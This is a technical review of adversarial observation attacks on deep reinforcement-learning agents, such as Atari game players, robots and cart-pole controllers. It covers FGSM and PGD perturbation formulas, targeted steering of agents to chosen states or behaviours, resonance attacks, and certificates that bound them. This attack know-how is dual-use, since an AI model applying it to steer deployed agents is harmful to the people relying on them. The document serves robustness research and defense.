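# Targeted and untargeted observation attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents

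## What an observation attack is and what its author may want

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself over many rounds to increase its total reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. An observation attack begins after training has ended. The attacker alters the camera image, sensor reading or game screen before it reaches the network, but does not change the network or the environment. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show that this works, using agents trained to play Atari games.

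An observation attack is untargeted if the attacker only wants the agent to perform worse, and targeted if the attacker has chosen a state for the agent to reach or a behaviour for it to adopt. In an example of a targeted attack from *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018), a self-driving vehicle is supposed to carry goods from a seaport to a sorting centre, but the attacker wants them delivered to the attacker's own property.

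### A trained agent playing Pong

Papers on observation attacks often use Pong, one of the simplest Atari games. The agent and a simple built-in opponent each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen, hitting a ball back and forth. In the version that Tretschk and colleagues describe, the agent receives a reward of +1 when the ball leaves the screen on the opponent's side, −1 when it leaves on the agent's side, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one complete game, with a score from −21 to +21.

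The network's input is a stack of the four most recent screens, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A single screen would show where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The output is one of six joystick actions: four directions, a button, and doing nothing. The rule that turns the input into an action, or into a probability for each action, is the agent's policy, written π.

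Three training methods recur in the experiments. A DQN (deep Q-network) estimates each action's Q-value, the total future reward that would follow from it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns from many copies of the game at once and trains an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates future reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also trains an actor and a critic, but limits how much a single update can change the action probabilities.

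### One step under attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack its standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. Zhang and colleagues add an attacker ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may use there. A step then runs as follows:

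1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The attacker picks a false observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The agent under attack, the victim, chooses an action a from π(·|ŝ), that is, from what it sees.
4. The environment moves to s′ according to p(s′|s,a), that is, from where things really stand, and the reward follows from what really happened.

The set B(s) usually contains everything within a distance ε of the true observation, where ε is the perturbation budget. The effect of an attack depends on how that distance is measured. Huang and colleagues capped the change to each pixel and made a DQN miss the ball using an image that became identical to the original when rounded to 8-bit values. An attacker would have to write this image directly to the network's input, since a normal image file could not store the difference. When they capped the total change instead, the best perturbation added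 a fake ball below the real one.

Older models did not quite fit observation attacks. In a partially observable decision process, the observations are noisy, but the noise follows fixed probabilities and no adversary chooses it. In a robust decision process, an adversary chooses the worst-case transitions, but the agent sees the true state.

Step 3 is the attacker's only way into the world. As Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out, a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision at that step. A doctored frame that leaves the action alone leaves the game alone. So everything the attacker achieves passes through one object, the attacked policy, which Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*,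 write as

π∘ν(a|s) = Σ ν(ŝ|s) π(a|ŝ),

with the sum running over the false observations ŝ. In words: to find how likely the victim is to take action a in the true state s, take each false observation, multiply the chance that the attacker shows it by the chance that the victim answers it with a, and add up.

Suppose the victim would move the paddle up with probability 0.9 on seeing the true frame, and the budget allows two false frames, which lower this probability to 0.6 and 0.2. If the attacker shows each false frame half the time, the probability becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Showing only the second frame lowers it to 0.2, and no mixture of the two goes lower, because a mixture only averages the victim's responses to each frame.

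Zhang and colleagues note that when the victim and the attacker are both fixed, π and ν combine into a single policy, and the ordinary theory of decision processes applies to it. Their smallest example has three states. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker shows the victim the second state when it is in the first, and the first state at all other times. This flips every choice and reduces the total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random in all three states earns less than the best policy when there is no attacker, but an attacker cannot reduce its reward, because its actions do not depend on what it sees.

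Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. An attacker who wants the victim to reach a particular state by a deadline must also track the number of steps left. Including that number in the state makes this case fit the assumption.

### From a gradient to a false frame

The attacker still has to find a ŝ that has the intended effect, and with 28,224 numbers to adjust, trying values at random is impractical. Attackers usually use the network's gradient instead, which shows whether slightly increasing each input number would raise or lower a chosen quantity.

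Huang and colleagues use a linear function, g(x) = w·x, to explain how tiny changes to many inputs add up when they all push the output in the same direction. If no input may change by more than ε, the output changes most when each input moves by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 28,224 inputs and an ε of 0.001, that shift is about 28 times the average absolute weight.

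The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this recipe to a real network by treating it as linear near the current input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, a*)).

Here x is the true observation, a* is the action to which the network gives the most weight, and J(x, a*) = −log π(a*|x) is a loss that grows as that action becomes less likely. Changing the observation to increase this loss pushes the victim away from a* without targeting a particular replacement. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its policy has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turn the Q-values into probabilities to compute the gradient, but the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

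To draw out one named action a†, the attacker puts a† into the loss and steps down instead of up:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, a†)).

This is an action-targeted perturbation. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used it with a† set to the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value. They objected to the first formula because making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. In Pong, for example, a paddle that no longer moves up may stand still.

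A single step relies on the linear approximation, which gets worse with distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) gives the iteration, which starts at x₀ = x:

xₙ₊₁ = clip_ε(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, a*))).

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps the result within ε of the original observation. To target a specific action a†, the attacker again changes the plus to a minus and replaces a* with a†. Schott and colleagues estimate that FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, while PGD requires tens to hundreds.

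*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Its DQN averaged 20.5 at Pong, and 19.9 with random noise added. With the same perturbation budget, FGSM lowered the average to −20.6, and ten steps of PGD lowered it to −21.0, the lowest possible score.

### What the attacker knows

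Both formulas require the victim's gradient, and therefore its architecture and weights. Researchers call an attacker with that knowledge white-box. Yamabe and colleagues distinguish two types of attacker with less access. A black-box attacker sees the victim's inputs and actions, while a no-box attacker sees only its inputs.

An attacker without the gradient can estimate it by feeding the victim many slightly different inputs, which takes hundreds to thousands of queries according to Schott and colleagues' survey. The attacker can also train a separate agent on the same task, compute the perturbation on that agent, and use it against the victim. Huang and colleagues found that this often works, though less well when the attacker did not know the victim's training algorithm. A third way is to use reinforcement learning to train a network that produces the perturbations. The victim is part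 of that network's environment, so the training requires only the results of the perturbations.

These labels describe what the attacker knows about the victim and indicate little about what it knows of the environment. Huang and colleagues call their transferred attack black-box, although their attacker has the simulator in which the victim trained. The simulator is useful but not necessary for an attacker who only wants an immediate mistake, but an attacker who wants the victim in a certain place forty steps later has to know, or learn, how the victim's actions affect the environment. The access an attack needs can also change over time. The attacking network of Tretschk and colleagues needs the victim's gradients while it trains, but only the stream of observations afterwards.

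### Five goals, from weak to strong

One can order attackers' goals by how much the attacker specifies.

| Goal | What the attacker specifies | Example in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong action | Only that the action should change | The paddle does anything except move up to the ball |
| Lowest reward | The victim's own reward, with the sign reversed | The victim loses every point |
| A named action | One action at one step | The paddle moves down now |
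| A named state | A screen and a number of steps, H | Forty steps from now the paddle is at the bottom and the ball at the top |
| A whole behaviour | A policy, or a reward of the attacker's own | The victim keeps hitting the middle fifth of the opponent's line |

This order does not rank the attacker's goals by difficulty or harm. An attacker who wants the agent to take a specific action only has to consider the current step, while one who wants the lowest possible reward can need a long plan.

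An attacker may want the agent to take any action other than the one it prefers, or may want it to earn the lowest possible reward. These goals are nearly the same in Pong, but they differ in a small grid world built by Qiaoben and colleagues. One square gives a reward of +1, another gives −1, and both end the episode. The best and worst routes share a square where the agent has to move right. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right there, which partly shields it from the penalty. To do the most damage, the attacker would have to leave the agent alone on that square.

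An attacker who specifies a target state does not care how the victim gets there, while one who specifies a target behaviour cares about every step. Yamabe and colleagues write the behaviour goal as choosing ν to minimise the distance between π∘ν and a target policy, an objective that does not include the victim's reward. In their example of a self-driving car, an attacker seeking the lowest reward would try to cause a crash somewhere along the route. A behaviour-targeted attacker might make the car slow down at a particular crossing to create a traffic jam, or take its passengers past a particular shop.

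The imposed behaviour can even improve the victim's performance. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues in which a targeted attack on a DQN agent playing Space Invaders raised its score close to the average for agents trained with Rainbow, a stronger method.

The attacker can also specify a reward instead of a policy, as Tretschk and colleagues did in Pong with a reward tied to the middle fifth of the line. They argue that a reward is more flexible than a target state and can also express one, since the attacker can give the reward only in that state. That seems right, so the last two rows of the table overlap.

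### The same attack under different labels

An attacker who specifies an action for the agent to take usually does so as a means to another goal, and untargeted attacks can use this method as readily as targeted ones. Pattanaik and colleagues, for example, specify the worst action at every step to reduce the agent's reward. In this report's terms, their attack is untargeted and its perturbations are action-targeted.

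The same goes for the strategically timed attack, one of two that Lin, Hong and colleagues introduced in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017). It perturbs only the steps at which a wrong action should reduce the reward most, and induces the action that the victim's policy ranks lowest. Lin and colleagues call that action the "misclassification target", a phrase from image recognition, where "targeted" means that the attacker has chosen the wrong label in advance. The word "target" can mislead here because the attack doesn't specify a state for the victim to reach. Its goal is the second in the table, the lowest reward, with fewer interventions.

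The literature does not classify these cases consistently. Qiaoben and colleagues list the strategically timed attack as untargeted and Pattanaik and colleagues' attack as targeted, although both push the victim towards its worst action to lower its reward. They also call their own attack targeted. It first trains a policy to collect as little of the victim's reward as possible, then perturbs the observations so that the victim imitates that policy. This is the method of a behaviour-targeted attack, but the goal is again the lowest reward. The survey by Wu and colleagues repeats these classes four years later. When Qiaoben and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are stronger, they are therefore comparing ways of making perturbations, and their claim does not concern whether an attacker can bring a victim to a chosen place.

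Schott and colleagues define "targeted" more precisely by separating short-term targets, which are usually actions, from long-term targets, which are states or behaviours. Under their definition, the strategically timed attack has a short-term target but no long-term one.

Lin and colleagues also introduced the enchanting attack, which has both. Its author picks a state and a number of steps H, plans a sequence of actions that should lead there, and uses action-targeted perturbations to make the victim take those actions one at a time. It belongs in the fourth row of the table. Later descriptions of this attack also differ from the original. Pattanaik and colleagues wrote as early as 2017 that it lures the agent into bad states, and Schott and colleagues write in their survey that it steers towards "the worst state". Lin and colleagues mention dangerous states as a reason to worry, but their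 method doesn't require the chosen state to be bad. In their own tests, they picked targets by taking random actions for H steps and recording the resulting game state, regardless of the score.

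## Theory: which behaviours a false observation can produce

An attacker who alters only observations has to work with the responses the victim already has. In a given state, the attacker can draw out an action only if the victim would take it on seeing some false observation within the budget. For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, such as a DQN, write π(ŝ) for the action it takes on seeing ŝ. The actions open to the attacker in state s are then

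A(s) = {π(ŝ) : ŝ ∈ B(s)}.

We call this the action set of s. It always contains the victim's normal action, because the attacker can show the true observation, and it never shrinks as ε grows. If it contains no other action, the attacker cannot change what the victim does in s.

The environment determines where these actions lead. Suppose it involves no chance, and let f(s,a) be the state that follows action a in state s. The states that the attacker can bring about after t steps are

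R₀ = {s₀}, Rₜ₊₁ = {f(s,a) : s ∈ Rₜ, a ∈ A(s)}.

So the attacker can lead the victim along a path if each action it requires is in the action set of the state where the victim must take it. If one of those actions is missing, another path may still lead to the same place. Even with every action available, the attacker can't change the environment's rules. For example, a Pong paddle needs several frames to cross the screen, whatever observations the network receives. If the environment involves chance, the attacker can choose among actions but not their outcomes, and so controls only how likely each path is.

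Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe the same limit in terms of whole policies. They consider the set of all policies the attacker can make the victim follow when the false observation in each state stays within ε of the true one. The attacker picks the false observation separately for each state, so any available response in one state can be combined with any available response in another. Ten states with two available actions each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. A cap on the number of perturbed steps would reduce this freedom, because perturbations used early would leave fewer for later.

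Some victims choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on what they see, so in each state the attacker can choose from a set of probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that this set has no gaps if the policy is continuous, as it is for an ordinary neural network. Suppose a victim with two actions normally moves up with probability 0.9. If an attacker can lower that to 0.2, it can also produce any value in between. For a robot whose actions are joint forces, the attacker can produce any force in a region around the normal one, and gets as close to the desired force as that region allows.

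### What disruption can miss

Qiaoben and colleagues sort attackers into three classes by how much they can choose:

- **Constant disruption.** In every state, the attacker moves the victim's response as far as possible from its normal one.
- **Timed disruption.** In each state, the attacker either applies the same kind of perturbation or leaves the observation alone.
- **Aiming at a target policy.** The attacker picks a policy and brings the victim's response in each state as close to it as the budget allows.

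A two-step example shows how the classes differ. In state A, the victim normally moves to state B, and any other action ends the episode with a reward of 0. In B, the victim has three actions, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and each ends the episode. Assume the attacker's budget is large enough to induce any action in either state.

| Attacker | What happens at A | What happens at B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
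| None | The victim moves on | It takes +1 | +1 |
| Constant disruption | The victim stops | It never gets there | 0 |
| Timed disruption, with a random wrong action at B | The victim moves on | It takes 0 or −1 | −0.5 on average |
| Aiming at a target policy | The victim moves on | It takes whichever the attacker wants | −1, 0 or +1 |

Constant disruption protects the victim because it keeps the victim away from B, the only state where it can lose. Timed disruption lets the victim reach B but doesn't control which wrong action it takes there. A targeted attacker can make the victim end on −1 every time, and could just as easily make it end on 0.

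Qiaoben and colleagues prove that in some environments no attack by constant disruption achieves the lowest possible reward against any optimal victim, and that the same is true of timed disruption. Their proof for constant disruption uses the grid world described earlier, where the best and worst routes share a square. For timed disruption they build a similar grid. At the critical square, the attacker can either leave the victim's move alone or cause the one wrong move that its algorithm produces. If a different move leads to the penalty, neither option will get the victim there.

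These propositions show only that such environments exist. In Pong, constant disruption brings the score down to −21, and a better plan cannot lower it further. The argument about timed disruption also applies only if the victim has at least three actions. With two, the attacker can get one action by leaving the victim alone and the other by disrupting it, so a timed attacker with a large enough budget controls the victim completely.

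Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, which makes the victim take its lowest-rated action at every step, also fails at A. The victim's Q-values assume that it will play well afterwards, so moving on is worth +1 and stopping is worth 0, and the attack makes the victim stop. The attacker is rating each action as if the attack will have no effect later, which Qiaoben and colleagues call the pessimistic assumption. Under their optimistic assumption, the attacker rates each action as if the victim will follow the worst possible policy from then on. Moving on is then worth −1, so the attacker lets the victim move on.

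The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues could do well in this example, because it induces the lowest-rated action only where the gap between the best and worst actions is large. That gap is 1 at A and 2 at B, so with a threshold between 1 and 2, the attack would not act at A and would collect −1 at B. But it would succeed only because the victim's normal route passes through B. If reaching B required a wrong turn in a state where the victim rated its actions almost equally, the attack would not force that turn.

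The same problem arises when the attacker can only shift probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove this with their own two-step example, in which the victim has only two choices at B. Suppose the victim moves on from A with probability 0.7, and at B takes +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Now suppose the attacker can shift the probabilities by up to 0.2 at A and up to 0.3 at B. Pushing the victim away from its preferred action in both states lowers the expected reward to 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.2. Making the victim *more* likely to move on at A, and less likely to take +1 at B, lowers it further, to 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.36.

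Both attackers in this calculation use their whole budget and differ only in direction. Sun and colleagues show that an attacker who wants the lowest possible reward can always achieve this by pushing the victim's response in each state as far as it will go in some direction. An attacker who wants a specific behaviour may have to push less far. For example, to make the victim move on from A with probability 0.8, the attacker would use only half of the available shift.

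### The inclusion theorem at small budgets

Qiaoben and colleagues also compare the policies that each class of attacker can produce. According to their theorem, "with an appropriate noise level" and an appropriate set of target policies, timed disruption can produce every policy that constant disruption can, and an attacker with a target policy can produce every policy that timed disruption can. They give this as a reason to look for the strongest attack in the last class.

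Under any limit on noise, a timed attacker can produce every behaviour a constant attacker can, since it may choose to disrupt every step. To extend the result to target policies, Qiaoben and colleagues remove the limit on noise and allow every policy as a target. They argue that the attacker can then turn the victim into any policy, including any that a timed attacker could produce. The proof therefore applies to an attacker who can show the victim anything, whereas attacks in practice work under a tight limit. Even without a limit, the argument requires that some observation make the victim act as the target policy would. A victim that acts at random whatever it sees, like the one in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, cannot be turned into any other policy.

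With a small budget, a targeted attacker can do less damage than an untargeted one. Suppose the budget at B is enough to make the victim take the reward of 0 but not the reward of −1. A targeted attacker who aims only for the worst policy keeps pushing the victim towards −1, which may fail to change its normal choice and leave it with +1. An untargeted attacker who accepts any wrong action reduces the reward to 0.

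That failure comes from a poor choice of target. An ideal attacker, which may target any policy and always finds the best perturbation, can target whatever policy the disruption would have produced and so match the disruption exactly. The inclusion therefore holds at every budget for an ideal attacker, by a simpler argument than the published one. But the theorem does not establish how much a target adds, because that depends on how many actions the action sets contain. If every set contains only the normal action and one other, timed disruption and aiming at a target produce the same policies.

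Qiaoben and colleagues bring the quality of the perturbations back in with a bound on their own attack, which aims at a policy trained to collect as little reward as possible. Let β be the largest relative error, over all states and actions, between the probabilities of the attacked policy and those of the target. If the target really is the worst policy, their result implies that the victim's reward exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

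Cβ/(1−γ) + √2·γC√β/(1−γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and C is the most that the attacked policy's choice in any one state can differ in value from the worst policy's. Take C = 1 and γ = 0.99. The excess can never be more than C/(1−γ) = 100 in any case, and the bound falls below 100 only if β is under about 0.005%. The guarantee thus requires almost perfect imitation in every state. A small budget gives no reason to expect that, so the case for this attack has to rest on experiments.

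### The attacker's own learning problem

Finding the best attack means working out which of the available actions to draw out in which state. Once the victim's policy is fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker becomes the agent, its "actions" are the false observations, and the victim is part of the environment. If the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the chance of landing in s′ is

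p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a).

When the victim sees ŝ in state s, the probability of moving to s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the chance that the victim takes the action on seeing ŝ times the chance that the action leads from s to s′. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives this formulation for an attacker who wants to minimise the victim's reward. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's expected reward.

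In a small environment with known rules, one can solve the problem exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the following equation leads to the victim's reward under the worst possible attack:

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)],

where the second sum runs over the next states s′. In the original A–B example, this amounts to working backwards. At B the attacker can get −1, so V(B) = −1. At A it can end the episode for 0 or let the victim move on for γ × (−1), which is lower. The attacker therefore leaves A alone.

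Yamabe and colleagues extend the formulation from the lowest reward to any reward the attacker chooses. This reward may depend on the victim's action, which the false observation does not determine if the victim's policy is stochastic, so they average the reward over the actions that could have led from s to s′, weighted by their probabilities. To keep the attacker within the budget, their proof uses a penalty so large that no later gain could offset it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has to be below −99. In their experiments, they instead restrict the false observations to B(s).

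This result covers any goal that the attacker can express as a reward, such as reaching a chosen state. But some behaviours are easier to demonstrate than to express as a reward, and Yamabe and colleagues address these in their main theorem.

The theorem applies when the distance between the attacked policy π∘ν and a target policy can be calculated with a discriminator, a function trained to tell the two policies apart by their transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. Many imitation-learning methods, in which an agent learns from demonstrations instead of rewards, use such distances. Once the discriminator is fixed, only one part of the distance depends on the attacker, and that part has the form of a total reward. This reward is higher when the victim's transitions under attack look like the target's. Yamabe and colleagues conclude that minimising the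 distance is the same as maximising this reward in the attacker's own learning problem.

In practice, training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker runs the victim under false observations, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting transitions from the demonstrations.
2. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose false observations that make them harder to distinguish.

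The alternation matters because the best discriminator depends on the current attacker. If the attacker matches the target perfectly, the best discriminator does no better than chance. It gives the same score to every transition it has seen, so maximising that score no longer singles out the right attacker. The theorem's equation is therefore too strong as a statement about a single fixed reward, but it does describe the attacker's half of each round. This complication does not arise when the attacker specifies the reward directly.

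### What the attacker needs to know

Even a behaviour-targeted attack doesn't require the victim's weights or gradients. A black-box attacker can give the discriminator states and actions. A no-box attacker, who doesn't see the actions, can give it pairs of successive states instead. This loses little information if the next state reveals which action the victim took, but more if several actions could have led to the same state.

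To learn the attack, the attacker must still run the victim, or a good copy of it, many times under false observations while seeing the true states. It also needs demonstrations of the target behaviour or a reward that describes it.

An attacker who knows the network has much less to learn. Without the gradient, an attacker on Pong has to learn which changes to 28,224 numbers have a useful effect. Sun and colleagues split the task in two for an attacker who has the gradient. A "director" learns by trial and error which of the six joystick actions to induce in each state, and an "actor" uses the gradient to find a frame that induces it. They prove that the best director, working with a perfect actor, gives the strongest attack within the budget. In practice, their actor takes a single FGSM step and their director is a trained network, so neither is perfect. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge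 that their method, which doesn't use the gradient, is less effective on images.

The theorem identifies the best available attacker, but even that attacker may perform poorly. For example, if every action set contains only the victim's normal action, all attackers produce the same behaviour and are equally optimal. The minimum distance to the target policy could be zero or very large, and the theorem does not establish which.

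### How large the action sets are

The behaviours a false observation can produce depend on the network, the state and the attack budget ε. Nobody can list a network's responses to every frame within ε. Sun and colleagues describe the set of policies an attacker can produce as "hard to compute", and their method avoids computing it.

Attacks and certificates can still narrow down an action set from both sides. A successful attack proves that an action is in the set by producing a frame that makes the victim take it, but a failed attack doesn't rule the action out, since a better search might have succeeded. A mathematical certificate can prove that no frame within the budget changes the victim's action, in which case the set contains only that action.

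Zhang and colleagues calculated how often such a certificate was available in four Atari games, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. For ordinary DQN agents, the share of certified actions was zero in all four games. For agents trained with a method designed to allow certification, it was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. No attack within that budget, targeted or untargeted, could therefore have changed any of these agents' actions in the Pong games tested.

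The zeros are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained another set of agents to resist attacks, without using the certification method in training, and their share of certified actions was also zero. Yet the Pong agent among them scored a perfect 21 under a ten-step PGD attack. Its action sets may have been small even though no one could prove it, or they may have contained harmful actions that the attack failed to find.

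A high rate below 100% also leaves an attacker some influence over the victim. The 98.4% in BankHeist is a share of the steps in the games that were played. If an attacker changes the victim's action at one of the remaining steps, the victim may reach states that never occurred in those games, and the rate does not cover the action sets in those states.

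## Theory: how control changes with the length of the episode

An attacker who can induce the right action now may still fail to have the victim in the right place forty steps later. It is tempting to say that control decays over time, but that could mean three different things:

- A long sequence of actions is less likely than a short one to go exactly as planned.
- A chosen state becomes harder to hit as the deadline moves further away.
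- The effect of the attack fades once the attacker stops altering observations.

Any of these can hold without the others. The small calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate this, and do not describe real agents.

### Exact sequences and chosen places

Suppose an attack induces the intended action with probability q at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of inducing H intended actions in a row is then q^H. Over 40 steps, this is 0.67 for q = 0.99, 0.13 for q = 0.95 and 0.0015 for q = 0.85. The attacker needs a q of about 0.983 for an even chance of inducing all 40 intended actions.

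An open-loop attacker, who fixes the whole plan in advance, faces these odds whenever the plan depends on the victim taking every intended action. After one wrong action, the victim may be in a state the plan didn't account for, where the remaining perturbations are no longer suitable. A closed-loop attacker chooses each perturbation based on the state the victim has actually reached, so a single failure sets the attack back much less.

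In a simple example, a victim moves one unit left or right along a line at each step. The attacker wants it to go right and succeeds with probability 0.85; otherwise it goes left. On average, the victim moves 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 units to the right per step. After 40 steps, its mean displacement is 28 units, with a standard deviation of √(40 × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 4.5. The chance that all 40 moves go right is only about 1 in 670, but the victim ends up far to the right in practically every run.

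The attacker can use the same pushes to move the victim to a particular spot, say ten units to the right. If the deadline is step 10, all ten actions have to be correct, and the chance of that is 20%. If the deadline is step 40, the attacker can push the victim right until it arrives and push it back whenever it leaves, and the chance that the victim is on the spot at the deadline is 82%.

| Steps | All actions correct | Displacement when always pushing right | On a spot ten units away at the last step |
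|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 7 ± 2.3 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 28 ± 4.5 | 82% |
| 160 | About 5 in a trillion | 112 ± 9.0 | 82% |

In this example, a later deadline makes the spot easier to hit until the victim has enough time to get there, and makes no difference after that. The result could differ if the target changed along with the deadline. Both changed when Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack, so their curves of success against H reflect both changes.

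The example also assumes that the victim can undo any move and that failures are independent. Real failures may cluster, because an attack that can't induce an action in one state will probably have trouble in similar states. In the extreme case, the attack works at every step in 85% of episodes and at no step in the rest. The action success rate is still 0.85 and the mean displacement after 40 steps is still 28, but the chance of a perfect sequence is 85% at any length, and the standard deviation of the displacement rises from 4.5 to about 29. The average action success rate therefore isn't enough to predict how control changes with H.

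### After the attack stops

A trained agent keeps reacting to its current state, which often undoes the attacker's work. Suppose the victim's control shrinks any deviation from its normal path by a tenth per step. After 20 steps, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the deviation is left, and after 40 steps, about 1.5%. In such a system, an attacker with a deadline gains little from early pushes and has to keep attacking until the end.

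Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a correction during an attack in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated four-wheeled robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over everything the robot observes, the robot strayed a little and sometimes came near hazards, but it recovered and reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on what lay in front of the robot, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

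The effect of an attack doesn't fade if the victim enters a state it can't leave. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, studied this in cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per step for up to 500 steps, but the episode ends early if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. They let an attacker force the victim's lowest-rated action at any step, and trained the attacker to do the most damage with the fewest interventions. Seven to nine forced actions lowered the scores of agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C) by about 490 of their 500 points.

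Most of these interventions came in the first steps of the episode. Behzadan and Hsu take this as evidence against the assumption, which they attribute to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the end. But an agent that loses 490 of 500 points has survived for only about ten steps. The attacker forced most of the actions until the pole fell, which ended the episode. The result shows how quickly an attacker can cause an irreversible failure, but not when to attack in a task where the victim can recover.

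False observations can also remain in the victim's memory. The Pong agent described earlier receives only the last four screens, so a false frame drops out of its input after four steps. Agents in the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment, carry a summary of past observations from one step to the next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for such agents, includes a test that perturbs only the first half of an episode to check whether the agent recovers in the second half.

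*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tested an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, on vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated tasks, a gap in performance remained after the patch was gone, and later interventions could recover less of the loss. Control experiments showed that neither the patch blocking the view, nor the size of the action errors, nor their tendency to point in one direction could explain the gap. The mechanism is still unknown, and the experiments covered only one family of patches.

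### Attacks that never stop

Fading matters less to an attacker who can keep going. Take the stable system again, and let the attacker add up to one unit of deviation at every step:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 1.

Here xₜ is the deviation at step t and wₜ is the attacker's push. If the attacker always pushes the same way, the deviation reaches 8.8 units after 20 steps and approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Near this limit, each new push does little more than offset the victim's correction. Lengthening the episode further therefore adds little to the deviation the attacker can cause, though it doesn't reduce the attacker's control of this system.

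Timing matters if the system oscillates. Changing 0.9 to −0.9 makes a deviation switch sides at every step as it shrinks. Constant pushing now produces a deviation of only about 0.5, because each push partly cancels the one before. Random pushes of +1 or −1 typically produce about 2.3, and pushes that alternate in step with the deviation produce 10 again. This effect is called resonance, and it is also how small, well-timed pushes send a child high on a swing.

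Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, used resonance to attack a neural network controlling a cart-pole, falsifying only the measured angle of the pole. Their attack uses a linear model of the controlled system to calculate Φ(k), the effect of an error in the reading on the true angle k steps later. To move the angle as far as possible at a chosen step T, the attack gives the error at each step t the same sign as Φ(T − t), so that all the effects add up.

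With false readings of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random perturbation never moved the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees. The designed sequence moved it by 0.44 degrees, about 29 standard deviations of the random result, within 2,500 steps (50 seconds of simulated time). A defender who relied on random testing would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

The sequence is an open-loop plan thousands of steps long. It works despite the q^H calculation because the attack doesn't need every action to be exactly right, and earlier errors shrink in a stable system. Its power is limited, since a tilt of 0.44 degrees is far from a fall. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on a linearised model of the cart-pole.

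They also derived a limit on what any attacker can do, however long the attack lasts. A certificate guarantees that for every observation within a certain range, the network's action stays within a second range. The model of the system then guarantees that these actions, combined with any false readings within the budget, keep the next observation inside the original range. If both guarantees hold, the system can never leave that range. With a limit of 0.7 degrees on the pole's deviation, this method certified safety against false readings 5.3 times as large as a traditional method could handle.

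Researchers still use certificates of this kind. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a program to verify that a system starting inside a bounded region stays there under any disturbance up to a given size. An attacker limited to such disturbances cannot drive the system to a target outside the region, however long the episode, but may still be able to steer it within the region.

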